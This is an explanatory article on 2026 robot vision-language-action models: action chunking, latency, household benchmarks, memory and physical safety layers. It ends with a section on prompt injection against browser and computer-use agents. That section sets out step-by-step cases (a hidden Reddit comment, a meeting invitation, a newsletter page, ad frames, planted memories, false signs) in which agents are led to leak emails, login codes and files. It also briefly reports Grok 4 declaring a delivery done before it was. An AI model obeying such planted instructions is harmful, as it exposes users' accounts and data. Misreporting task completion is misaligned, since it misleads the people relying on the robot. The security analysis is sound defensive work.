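If a number in the chunk starts at a noise value of −1.2 and its correct value is 0.8, the direction is 2.0. Each of the ten updates adds 0.2, so the number reaches 0.8 after the tenth. In practice, the network only estimates the direction, and the estimate changes between updates.

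The random start matters because people do the same task in different ways. Suppose the gripper passes a mug on the left (−1) in half the recordings and on the right (+1) in the other half. A network trained to give a single answer with the smallest squared error would output the average, 0, and drive the gripper into the mug. Flow matching moves noise that starts right of centre to near +1 and noise that starts left of centre to near −1, so the gripper passes on one side. RT-2's tokens can also represent both options, so the main advantages of flow matching over RT-2 are speed and smooth movement.

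The model is fast because it divides the work between two parts. The larger part, which has three billion parameters and started out as an ordinary vision-language model, processes the images and the instruction once per chunk. An "action expert" with 300 million parameters then does the ten updates. With three cameras and a consumer graphics card, the first stage took 46 milliseconds and the second took 27.

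### Reacting between chunks

On robots that receive 50 commands a second, π0 carries out 25 actions before it computes a new chunk, so it takes in new images only twice a second. In between, it follows the old chunk regardless of what the cameras show, so its actions can be stale. A cup that slips free just after the robot takes in an image can fall more than a metre in that half-second. In *CLIFT* (2026), a humanoid running Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device model completes a 1.6-second chunk before planning the next one.

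Looking more often only helps if the robot can use the result in time. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) measures the delay in control steps, as the computing time $\delta$ divided by the length of a control step $\Delta t$, rounded down:

$$d = \left\lfloor \frac{\delta}{\Delta t} \right\rfloor$$

π0's 73 milliseconds and a control step of 20 milliseconds give $d = 3$. If the robot waits for the new chunk, it pauses each time. If it keeps moving, the first three actions of the new chunk are already in the past when the chunk arrives. The rest may not fit either, for example if the old chunk was passing the mug on the left and the new one goes right.

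*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) trains the model with the next $d$ actions already fixed, so each new chunk has to continue from them. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model uses this method with simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points out that such methods become more important as models grow and control rates rise.

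Developers can also shorten the computation. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) starts from the last ten actions the robot carried out instead of from noise. The next movement often resembles the last one, so the starting point should already be close to it. In its set-up for π0.5, the method needs one update per chunk of actions and computes a new chunk after five actions. The evaluation used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, so the results are weak evidence about real contact.

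### A slow model and a fast one

Large models interpret a scene better than small ones, but they are too slow to control a limb, so many robot systems run separate parts at different speeds. The rates below come from the developers' papers, except those for the two Helix systems.

| System | Slower part | Movement commands per second |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2 (55B) | None | 1–3 |
| RT-2 (5B) | None | About 5 |
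| π0 | New chunk every 0.5 or 0.8 s | 50 or 20, depending on the robot |
| π0.7 | New chunk every 15 or 25 commands; new goal image at least every 4 s | 50 or 20, depending on the robot |
| Helix | Scene model at 7–9 updates per second | 200 |
| Helix 02 | Scene model, rate not stated | 200 joint targets, then 1,000 motor commands |

The company Figure built a system called Helix to control its humanoid robots. According to Curiosity, an online catalogue of AI models, a model with about seven billion parameters interprets the scene and the request and summarises them as a list of numbers. A second model, with only 80 million parameters, uses those numbers to move the robot's arms, torso, head and fingers.

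The 2026 version, Helix 02, also controls the robot's legs. It has a third network, with ten million parameters, that handles balance and contact, according to Alex Knowledge Base's *Introducing Helix 02*, a set of notes on Figure's own description. Figure's evidence is mainly demonstrations, such as a four-minute dishwasher task in its own *Introducing Helix 02*. According to the same notes, Figure hasn't published failure rates or said whether the system uses flow matching.

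Google splits the work between two models that developers can obtain separately. The reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the steps and tracks progress, while a vision-language-action model moves the robot (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). According to Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the planner can work with any vision-language-action model. Neither announcement gives control rates. *CLIFT* adds a controller below the vision-language-action model on a humanoid robot. The model sets target angles for the arms and hands, along with a walking speed and direction. The controller, trained by reinforcement learning, turns these into commands for every joint while keeping the robot upright.

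The split brings back part of SayCan's problem, because a short instruction leaves out a lot. "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the gripper should grasp the handle. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) adds pictures for this reason. One model writes the next subtask, and an image generator then draws the view each camera should have once the robot has done it. The movement model receives both. The two slower models run alongside it, and it always uses their latest output, so the arm doesn't have to wait.

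People can read and replace written subtasks, unlike the numbers that Helix passes between its models. Ai and colleagues gave π0.7 step-by-step instructions for loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. They could then train the subtask model on those instructions to guide the robot without a person.

### Finding things in a room

For a robot, grounding means working out which object an instruction refers to, where the object is and how the robot can act on it. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) uses the term "embodied reasoning" for the wider ability that includes grounding.

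Unlike a button on a screen, the graspable part of a mug has no exact border. A robot may be able to grip the handle from one side but not the other. The right place to grip also depends on the robot. Ai and colleagues moved shirt folding from light arms to a longer, heavier pair, whose shape, grippers and position over the table required a different strategy.

A position in a camera image is also incomplete, since it gives a direction but no distance. For a simple camera, an object's sideways distance from the centre line is

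$$X = \frac{Z\,u}{f}$$

where $Z$ is its distance from the camera, $u$ is how many pixels it is from the centre of the image, and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With $f = 500$ and $u = 100$, the object is 10 centimetres to the side if it is half a metre away, and 20 centimetres if it is a metre away. An arm that guesses the wrong distance misses, although it has found exactly the right pixel.

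More cameras help, and π0.7 uses up to four, including one on each wrist. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the April predecessor of its current planner, improved at spatial reasoning and at combining several views. Vision-language-action models generally don't calculate $X$ and $Z$ as separate quantities. RT-2 learned directly which movement should follow from which image, so it worked without a calibrated camera.

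Grounding also includes judging whether an action is possible. SayCan did this explicitly with its second factor, which gives "pick up the apple" a high value only when an apple is within view. In a vision-language-action model, the same knowledge is implicit in the movements, so there is no separate estimate of whether a drawer will open that a person could check. Google's planner restores some of this explicit judgment by assessing whether a task is possible and asking a person for help when it is unsure.

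Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on two kinds of difficult instruction. The first kind, such as picking up "the fruit on the largest plate", requires the robot to compare objects before it reaches for one. π0.7 did better on these than earlier models, and better still with goal images, because the image generator had learned about objects and scenes from the web. The second kind contradicted the training data, in which robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. A model trained on this data can learn to do that whenever it sees the scene and ignore the words. π0.7 followed the reversed instruction much more often than earlier models.

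### New training data in 2026

Developers have also changed robots' training data. Earlier models learned mostly from good demonstrations, because a model that also imitates poor ones tends to blend the two. π0.7 learns from failures as well. Each recording has labels for its length, its quality from 1 to 5, and any segment that contains a mistake. When the robot works, the harness prompts the model with labels for quality 5, no mistakes and a fast time. In Ai and colleagues' tests, the model performed worse without these labels. It also performed worse without recordings of robots acting on their own in earlier evaluations, some of them controlled by specialised models trained with reinforcement learning.

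Models can also learn from ordinary video, which shows how objects move and fall even though it contains no motor commands. *HuGe* (2026) distinguishes vision-language-action models from world-action models, which use video by building on systems that predict how it will continue. *HuGe* itself keeps three existing vision-language-action designs unchanged, trains them on demonstrations filmed from a person's own viewpoint, and then uses robot data to adapt them to a humanoid's body.

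Google aims to reduce the data each new robot needs. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. This is Google's claim about its own product, and the announcement doesn't give success rates for the adapted robots.

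## How reliable and how safe are robots on long tasks?

In the main simulated test of household work, the strongest robot systems of 2026 succeed in fewer than half of their attempts, and they often fail at tasks they have completed before. Results from real homes are scarcer and come from far fewer trials.

### A hundred chores in a simulated house

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a contest in a physics simulator, with tasks that range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The simulated robot has a wheeled base, two arms, a camera on its head and one on each wrist. The 2026 contest had 100 tasks, and for each one teams could train on 200 recordings of people steering the robot. The average recording lasts just under six minutes, and the robot has 1.5 times the average human time to finish each task.

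An attempt succeeds if every goal condition holds at the end. The Q-score gives partial credit for the share of conditions met. Success and the Q-score correspond to binary completion and the partial score in OSWorld 2.0.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* lists a success rate of 12.4% on the held-out test for the 2025 winner. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports 41.2% for the 2026 runner-up, which uses a world-action model, a type of model that builds on video prediction. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 45.4% for a system called A²-MEAS. The team that won in 2025 placed ninth with the entry described in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026).

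| System | Tasks | Full success | Q-score | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 50 | 12.4% | 0.260 | Held-out test |
| 2026, second place | 100 | 41.2% | 0.615 | Held-out test |
| 2026, A²-MEAS | 100 | 45.4% | 0.641 | Developers' own, public set |
| 2026, ninth place | 100 | 27.3% | 0.446 | Developers' own, public set |

The two years' scores aren't directly comparable because half the tasks are new and the time limit is tighter. On the 50 tasks used in both years, the score of Larchenko and colleagues' learned policy rose from 0.260 to 0.371, so at least part of the progress is real.

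A²-MEAS completed 88 of the 100 tasks at least once in ten attempts. It succeeded in 454 of its 880 attempts at those 88 tasks, or about 52%. Its performance varied widely between tasks, with a Q-score of at least 0.8 on 34 of them.

A single failed grasp ends many attempts. Larchenko and colleagues point out that the human recordings contain almost no recoveries from mistakes. When they added scripted recoveries to the training data for the radio task, success rose from about 50% to 60–75%. But writing recoveries for 100 tasks took too long, and the benefit shrank as the main model trained further.

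### A language model at the controls

The same team gave GPT-6 Astra 14 tasks, in which it chose goals such as a gripper position or a movement of the base. An ordinary controller turned each goal into 30 commands a second. Astra's Q-score on these tasks averaged 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the team's learned policy.

The comparison favours Astra, because the team chose tasks that its own policy did poorly on. The simulation also paused while Astra computed its next move. A typical attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated events, and cost tens of dollars. Astra could work out how to do these tasks, but the result is not evidence that it could control a moving robot in real time.

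Another group used Astra for all 100 tasks and reported 37% full success with one attempt per task. According to He and colleagues, preparation and execution together took more than 400 minutes per task. Smaller general models have produced uneven results. In *RoboHarness* (2026), Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 0.87 at picking up trash, ahead of the two best entries from 2025, but 0.40 at turning on a radio, where the 2025 runner-up scored 1.0. The model had five attempts at each task and followed instructions that a person had written for that task.

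### When the camera moves

LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects, for example putting a bottle in a basket. Leading models succeed more than 95% of the time, but the test tasks differ from the training tasks only by tiny shifts in where the objects start. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) scored 91.7% without training a policy, by looking up similar moments in the training recordings and repeating the recorded movements.

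*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes the tasks in seven ways and has 10,030 variants. Under the official rules, models train only on the standard recordings (*DIVA*, 2026). The table shows two models from the original study and two from 2026, MCF-Proto (*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, 2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026). A dash means there is no figure.

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | MCF-Proto | ΔWAM |
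|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | – | 98.2% |
| Camera position | 15.8% | 59.7% | 69.7% | 60.9% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 66.0% | 96.2% |
| Wording | 61.0% | 81.5% | 80.1% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 86.8% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 93.3% | – |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 84.0% | – |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | 82.1% | 58.4% |

Newer models hold up better on average but still have weaknesses. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0.5 averages 84.6% across the changes, and *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) reports 85.7%. The second paper also lists VLANeXt at 83.9%, though VLANeXt's developers chose their model's design by its score on this benchmark. The first paper's own model lost less than two points from changes in lighting, background or noise, but fell to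 9.8% when the camera moved. That would be a serious weakness in a home, where someone can easily knock a camera.

Fei and colleagues found evidence that wording has little effect because models can ignore the instruction. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one of the four groups of tasks hardly changed. When they changed the instruction to ask for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and models tended to carry on with the original task. A robot that ignores which object a person names might also ignore a correction partway through a task.

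*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an even steeper fall. Success rates above 90% dropped to nearly zero when objects moved or the task changed slightly. The best result under position changes was 38%, for π0.5 on one group of tasks. When the target bottle was removed, a model still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed the gripper on air. It could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when told to do both in one instruction.

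The layout scores in LIBERO-Plus are much higher partly because they average results from two changes, adding objects to the table and moving the target. Several models performed well with extra objects but badly when the target was moved, which the average obscures.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised movements and scenes. The narrow training data is probably part of the cause. If the soup is always in nearly the same place, a model can do well in training without learning to look for it. π0.7, which trained on more varied recordings, was better at following instructions that contradicted its usual behaviour. But a household robot that its owner adapts with a few dozen demonstrations could easily end up memorising in the same way.

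### How many trials are enough?

Real-world tests avoid the simulator's approximations, but they are slow and hard to standardise. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) spreads the work over seven academic institutions that use the same type of robot. Evaluators compare two policies at a time instead of following one fixed list of tasks. More than 600 of these comparisons produced a ranking of seven policies, which the researchers found more accurate than rankings from conventional centralised testing. However, a ranking doesn't measure how often the best policy breaks something.

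Physical Intelligence tests its robots in kitchens they haven't seen in training. In *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026), the robot had to collect the ingredients and cookware for a recipe, or clean up a messy kitchen, with ten attempts per task or recipe. Ten attempts are enough to show a large improvement but too few to estimate how often rare failures happen. If attempts are independent, a robot that fails 26% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Showing with similar confidence that a robot fails less than 1% of the time would take about 300 attempts without a failure.

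### Passing the butter

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in practical jobs, designed *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) to study planning without the difficulty of controlling an arm. The company put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a tray and no arms. At each step, the model chose one action, such as driving a certain distance, taking a photo, going to a point on a map or messaging a person. Existing software handled mapping and steering.

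Each model attempted six tasks five times. For comparison, three people operated the robot through a web page, with the same tools as the models and no advance knowledge of the tasks or the building.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Identify the bag with butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
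| Notice that the user has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user takes the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in short moves | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Each model made 30 attempts, and the results for Gemini and Claude differ by a single attempt. The gap between models and people is much too large to be chance. Several failures occurred because the model treated arriving as the end of the job. Grok 4, for example, announced that it had delivered the butter, then returned to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. On the route to the kitchen, models often chose points in a straight line through walls, and Sharrock and colleagues attributed Claude's 60% to luck.

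Extra training for robots didn't help here. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had tuned for reasoning about physical space, averaged 27%.

These models all date from 2025, so the 40% is a poor guide to what Astra or Claude Opus 5 could do. The test also used only one robot in one building.

### Has the salt gone in?

A robot that acts only on current observations has no record of what was put in a closed drawer or whether it has already salted the soup. In one of Torne and colleagues' tests, a person hid an object in one of four drawers, and the memoryless π0.6 model found it 25% of the time, which is chance. The model also did no better than chance, at 50%, when deciding whether a coffee grinder needed another scoop.

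Keeping every camera image for 15 minutes would take too long to process, so their system, MEM, has two kinds of memory. A planner chooses the next subtask $l'$ and rewrites a short text memory. A movement model then produces the actions $a$:

$$(l', m') \sim \pi_{\text{plan}}(o, m, g), \qquad a \sim \pi_{\text{move}}(o_{\text{recent}}, l', g)$$

Here $g$ is the goal, $o$ is the current observation, $m$ and $m'$ are the old and new text memories, and $o_{\text{recent}}$ is a series of recent observations. The text records what happened long ago, for example that three bowls are in the top right cabinet, but omits the bowls' colours because the rest of the task doesn't depend on them. The recent images preserve details that are hard to put into words, such as the angle at which a grasp slipped.

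The images cover up to 54 seconds, with 18 frames per camera. A standard image model would compare every patch of every frame with all the others. For $n$ patches and $K$ frames, that means $n^2K^2$ comparisons. MEM compares patches within each frame and then compares each patch with the same patch in earlier frames, which takes

$$Kn^2 + nK^2$$

comparisons. With 1,000 patches and 18 frames, the number falls from 324 million to about 18 million.

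Removing either the image memory or the text memory made the robot worse at long tasks. Without the images, it could get stuck washing the same plate because it couldn't tell how long it had been washing it. Without the text, it lost track of the recipe and of which doors it had opened. Memory also helped with short tasks. After failing to open a fridge, the robot could try the other side of the door, whereas the version without memory had no record of the attempt. Physical Intelligence says MEM can follow tasks for up to 15 minutes.

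A full list of past subtasks worked much worse than MEM's edited memory. In training, people usually pick up a bowl once. A robot that fails three times would add "pick up bowl" to its list three times, which never occurred in training. MEM updates its text only after the bowl is in the gripper.

Other designs from 2026 also store task progress separately from recent images. *HiMe* (2026) keeps a plan that gives each step a status such as pending or done, much as ATMem does on phones. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) moves to the next stage only when the camera image indicates that the current one is complete, and reports fewer skipped steps.

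In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, some robots track progress as a stage number instead of text. The 2025 winner divided each recording into equal slices of time. Its developers later found that only half the frames in a typical slice belonged to the same step, so they replaced the slices with stages based on what the robot was doing. The 2026 runner-up kept equal slices and still scored far higher, so accurate stages can't be the main reason for its lead.

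Memory can also introduce errors that later camera images don't reveal. For example, if the robot misses the pot but the planner records the salt as added, later images of the soup won't show the mistake.

### Speed, force and a stop button

Several layers of protection can limit the harm a robot's mistakes do to people. The lowest layer is in the motor controllers, which cap the speed and force of each joint regardless of what the model commands. The next layer, collision avoidance, uses sensors to slow or redirect the robot when something is in its path. An emergency stop lets a person halt the robot without going through the model. The highest layer checks whether an action makes sense.

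Speed limits matter partly because a robot keeps moving before it reacts. If it travels at speed $v$, takes time $t$ to react and then brakes at a rate $a$, it covers the distance

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it stops. Suppose a robot looks at new images every half second, as π0 does, and brakes at 2 m/s². At 1 m/s it needs up to 75 centimetres to stop, and at 0.2 m/s about 11. A fast collision sensor that works independently of the model would shorten the reaction time and so reduce both distances.

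Larchenko and colleagues set a speed limit of 0.2 m/s after long base movements made their simulated robot fall over. Their controller also stops a movement when the robot's measured speed doesn't match the command. But Astra received no contact or force readings, so it had to judge from images and finger positions whether a grasp was holding. A real robot would need a separate force limit to make up for the missing readings.

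### A soft toy on a hot stove

A robot can place a soft toy on a hot stove without breaking any limit on speed, force or collisions. Preventing the fire therefore requires knowing that a hot stove can set the toy alight.

The ASIMOV benchmark, from *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), tests this kind of judgement. Each question describes a situation, sometimes with an image, and asks a model whether an instruction is desirable. The score is the model's agreement with people's answers. The paper also tests whether giving models a "constitution", a written set of rules such as Asimov's three laws of robotics, brings their answers closer to people's. A further experiment has a model amend the rules and examines how specific they should be.

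A good score would show that a model recognises a dangerous instruction when somebody asks about it. A robot must also notice dangers that nobody mentions, and then move safely. In *Butter-Bench*, a model spotted stairs and tried to warn people about them, but it drove the robot closer to take a photo and went over the edge. Models had earlier steered the robot down stairs because they didn't know it had wheels. Telling them fixed that problem, but Sharrock and colleagues consider it impractical to list every physical limitation of a more complex robot.

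Semantic checks also work only if the movement model follows the corrected instructions. A planner may correctly replace "put the toy on the stove" with "put the toy on the shelf", but a movement model that ignores changed instructions, as several did in LIBERO-Plus, could still move toward the stove.

### No snapshot, and no safe pause

Larchenko and colleagues used saved snapshots to prepare Astra for household tasks, as developers do with agents on test computers. Astra saved the simulated scene before attempting a difficult part of a task, then checked which goal conditions held and restored the scene if the attempt had failed. It then wrote down what worked. With these notes, 8 of 17 first attempts on unfamiliar layouts succeeded in the last two days of practice.

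The saved scenes were available only during practice. In a real kitchen, a robot has to continue from whatever state its mistake leaves, such as an egg on the floor or a bottle out of reach. Practicing in simulation still helps, but the simulator has to match the robot closely. Practice on a simulated robot with a lighter base and different cameras didn't carry over even to another simulated robot.

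Supervision by a second model also helps less when actions can't be undone. The same team had GPT-6.1 Sol watch the cameras and call in Astra when the learned policy got stuck. On one task, two supervised runs averaged a Q-score of 0.67, against 0.17 without supervision, but Astra never intervened in one of the supervised runs. The team could not attribute any gain to the interventions and left the system out of its entry.

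Pausing is the other method that carries over badly from computer-use agents to robots. A computer-use agent that is unsure can usually stop and ask, since an open document will stay as it is. A two-legged robot in mid-stride needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power may make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. An arm holding a pan of hot oil may drop it if the power is cut, but freezing in place could leave the pan above somebody's hand.

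A robot therefore needs a safe way to stop for each situation, such as lowering its load or taking one more step before it cuts power. Those movements have to work without the language model, which may be slow, disconnected or the cause of the problem. In the BEHAVIOR entry, the learned policy took over whenever Astra missed its time limit three times in a row. That kept the simulated robot moving, but a real robot should fall back on the safest available movement, which may not be the one most likely to finish the task.

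## How can content on a screen take over an agent?

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent acts for someone other than its user. In developers' own tests, the newest models resist almost every attempt. But attackers can try many times, and OpenAI has admitted that these attacks are unlikely ever to disappear completely, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*.

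### From a Reddit comment to an inbox

Brave, which makes its own browser, demonstrated an attack on Comet, a browser from Perplexity with a built-in agent. Playtech's *Browserul care face totul în locul tău poate vedea totul despre tine* describes the steps:

1. The attacker hid instructions in a comment on the discussion site Reddit.
2. A user opened the post and asked Comet to summarise it.
3. Comet read the hidden text along with the rest of the page.
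4. It followed the hidden text to the user's Perplexity account page and extracted the email address.
5. It triggered a one-time login code and went into the user's Gmail to get it.

The attack was possible because the model receives the request and the page as one sequence of tokens. The harness can label which text came from the user, and training can teach the model to give that text priority. But training doesn't guarantee that priority, and nothing else in the model enforces it, so words on the page can still steer the agent's actions as the user's words do.

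Other researchers have used different entry points:

- **A meeting invitation.** Instructions in the invitation made Comet send files from the user's computer to an outside server. In a variant, they took over the user's account with the password manager 1Password, if its extension was unlocked. Perplexity has since fixed both problems, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam* (2026).
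- **A newsletter page.** The security firm Zenity asked OpenAI's Atlas browser to sign up for a newsletter. Hidden text on the page sent the agent to WhatsApp, where it asked every contact to sign up too (Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*).
- **An email.** In the EchoLeak case of June 2025, hidden instructions in a message took effect when the user asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise the inbox, as IlSoftware.it's *Browser AI sotto attacco* recounts.

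In the newsletter case, the planted steps were hard to distinguish from the task because the user had asked the agent to follow a sign-up process. Zenity calls this "intent collision".

These examples are researchers' demonstrations, but real attackers are also trying this kind of attack. IlSoftware.it reports that Unit 42, a security research group, saw the first large-scale ones in late 2025, including attempts to get past checks on advertisements.

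### Why screens widen the problem

A computer-use agent has to read whatever is on the screen, including adverts, product reviews and messages from strangers. An attacker can plant instructions in any of these. The planted text can be inside an image, where a filter for ordinary text won't find it. Agents that read a page's code also receive text that people can't see, such as white letters on a white background.

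The agent can also act as the user in accounts where the user is already signed in, so Zenity didn't need a password or a flaw in WhatsApp.

Agents are useful partly because they can carry information between sites, such as copying travel dates from an email into a booking form. An attacker who controls one page can exploit this ability to reach data on another.

### Seven browsers and the wall between websites

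Browsers normally enforce a same-origin policy, which stops a page from one origin (roughly, one website's address) from reading or changing content from another. If a user has a bank's site and a malicious site open side by side, the malicious site can't read the user's balance.

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026), a University of Washington study, tested how the agents in seven browsers treat this rule. In late January and early February 2026, the researchers ran the tests on pages they had built, which contained a frame (a smaller page embedded in the main one) from a different site. Many adverts appear in such frames.

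| Browser agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads passwords shown as dots | Types into pages when asked | Obeys the page when told to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave, Edge and Firefox | No | No | No | No |

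An attack can combine these abilities. Suppose a page with private information also contains a malicious advert, whose own code cannot read the rest of the page. When the user asks for a summary, the agent reads the whole page, including hidden instructions in the advert to enter the summary into a form inside it. If the agent follows them, the form sends the private information to the attacker.

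Roesner and Kohlbrenner made this attack work on Atlas in both directions between the frame and the outer page. They conclude that the same-origin policy in such browsers is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. For Claude for Chrome, Gemini and Comet, they showed that the necessary access exists but found no working injection.

The last column of the table is weak evidence about real attacks, because the user's prompt told the agent to follow the page's instructions. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete injection attack. Zenity also tested products from several companies and found Atlas the best protected, although Zenity still got past its defenses. I would therefore not rank the browsers by this one test.

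The more restricted browsers weren't entirely safe either. Edge's agent could not read frames, but it could read the user's other open tabs without asking. The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now, while the researchers' April 2026 summary advises caution.

### Planted memories

An injection normally ends with the session, but one that reaches the agent's stored memory can return in later tasks. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab reported in July 2026 that attackers can use instructions planted in memory files against both current and future sessions, with results that vary by system, model and objective. False facts can also do damage without any instructions. Atlas, Gemini and Comet all combined information from earlier chats about different sites, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe how a phishing page could exploit this. The agent might recognise the fake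 bank site during the visit but save its phone number, then give that number to the user weeks later as the bank's. Ordinary memory errors can have the same effect, but here the attacker chooses the error. An agent could guard against this by storing each memory's source and checking it before using the memory.

### Instructions on physical signs

A robot's camera can also deliver an injection. If a planner reads text in images, a notice on a wall or a label on a box enters its context together with the owner's request. A false notice could send a delivery robot to the wrong room. Ignoring all signs would be unsafe, since a robot should obey "wet floor" or "no entry". Anyone can print a notice, and it has no address to check as a website does. The planner is probably more exposed than the model that controls movement, because several of the movement models tested in LIBERO-Plus made little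 use of words. The attack rates that developers publish come from software agents, so they are a poor guide to how often a false sign would work. Limits on where a robot may go and how much force it may use would still apply after a successful attack.

### How often do attacks succeed?

An attack success rate means little unless we know how many attempts the attacker gets, whether the attacker adapts to the model's responses, and whether the product's safeguards are on.

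Older models were often easy to fool. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents by giving them harmless requests and showing them misleading pop-ups written to suit the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked the option that meant trusting the pop-up in 94% of 50 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 44%. An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked that option in any of three runs, and the pop-ups did not adapt to the agent's responses. Across the full benchmark, which also includes harms without an attacker, rates averaged 3.8 times those on OS-Harm, a safety benchmark from 2025.

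Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, its published safety report on the model, reports tests with attackers who adapt. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The models reasoned before acting in all of these tests.

| Test | Model | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
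| Graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) |
| Graphical interface | Claude Opus 5 | 200 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser | Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |
| Browser | Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

Opus 5 is much more resistant than Opus 4.8 in both settings, but newer models aren't always more resistant. Mythos 5 failed 29.7% of the browser attempts without safeguards, while the smaller Sonnet 5 failed 0.93%. Attackers had no successes against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, but they might still be able to break up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

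Anthropic and OpenAI also use a collection of fixed attacks from the security firm Gray Swan. The collection covers coding and other tools as well as screens. Anthropic's version has 1,130 attacks. Against Claude Opus 5 without added safeguards, attackers succeeded in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The corresponding rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which Anthropic tested through OpenAI's public service, were 3.1% and 20.0%.

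OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a larger set of 1,810 attacks with safeguards on. It reports attack success rates within 15 attempts of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Because Sol's score differs so much between the two versions of the test, Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%.

### What a hundred attempts add up to

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

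$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $k = 100$, this is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$, so an attack that succeeds 1% of the time would probably succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

Real attack attempts are usually not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests in which a single attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%.

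The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. In an extreme case, attacks would always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest. The average success rate would then be 1%, and 100 attempts at each scenario would still break only that one. The 0.54% attack success rate against Opus 5 on graphical interfaces is close to this case, since it amounts to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, attacks would have broken about nine of the 14 scenarios.

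Attackers can also benefit when attempts on an agent are not independent. Guardio, another security firm, intercepted Comet's running commentary on what it found suspicious and used it to rewrite a phishing page until the agent entered the user's credentials, which took less than four minutes. The Hacker News points out that a page that works on one copy of an agent works on every user's copy.

A laboratory attacker also has advantages that a real one often lacks. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know exactly how an agent is deployed, and that repeated attempts make them more likely to be detected.

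### Training the model to resist

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for effective injections. In OpenAI's internal tests of planted content, the attacks' success rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. Another test used a simulated message board containing instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

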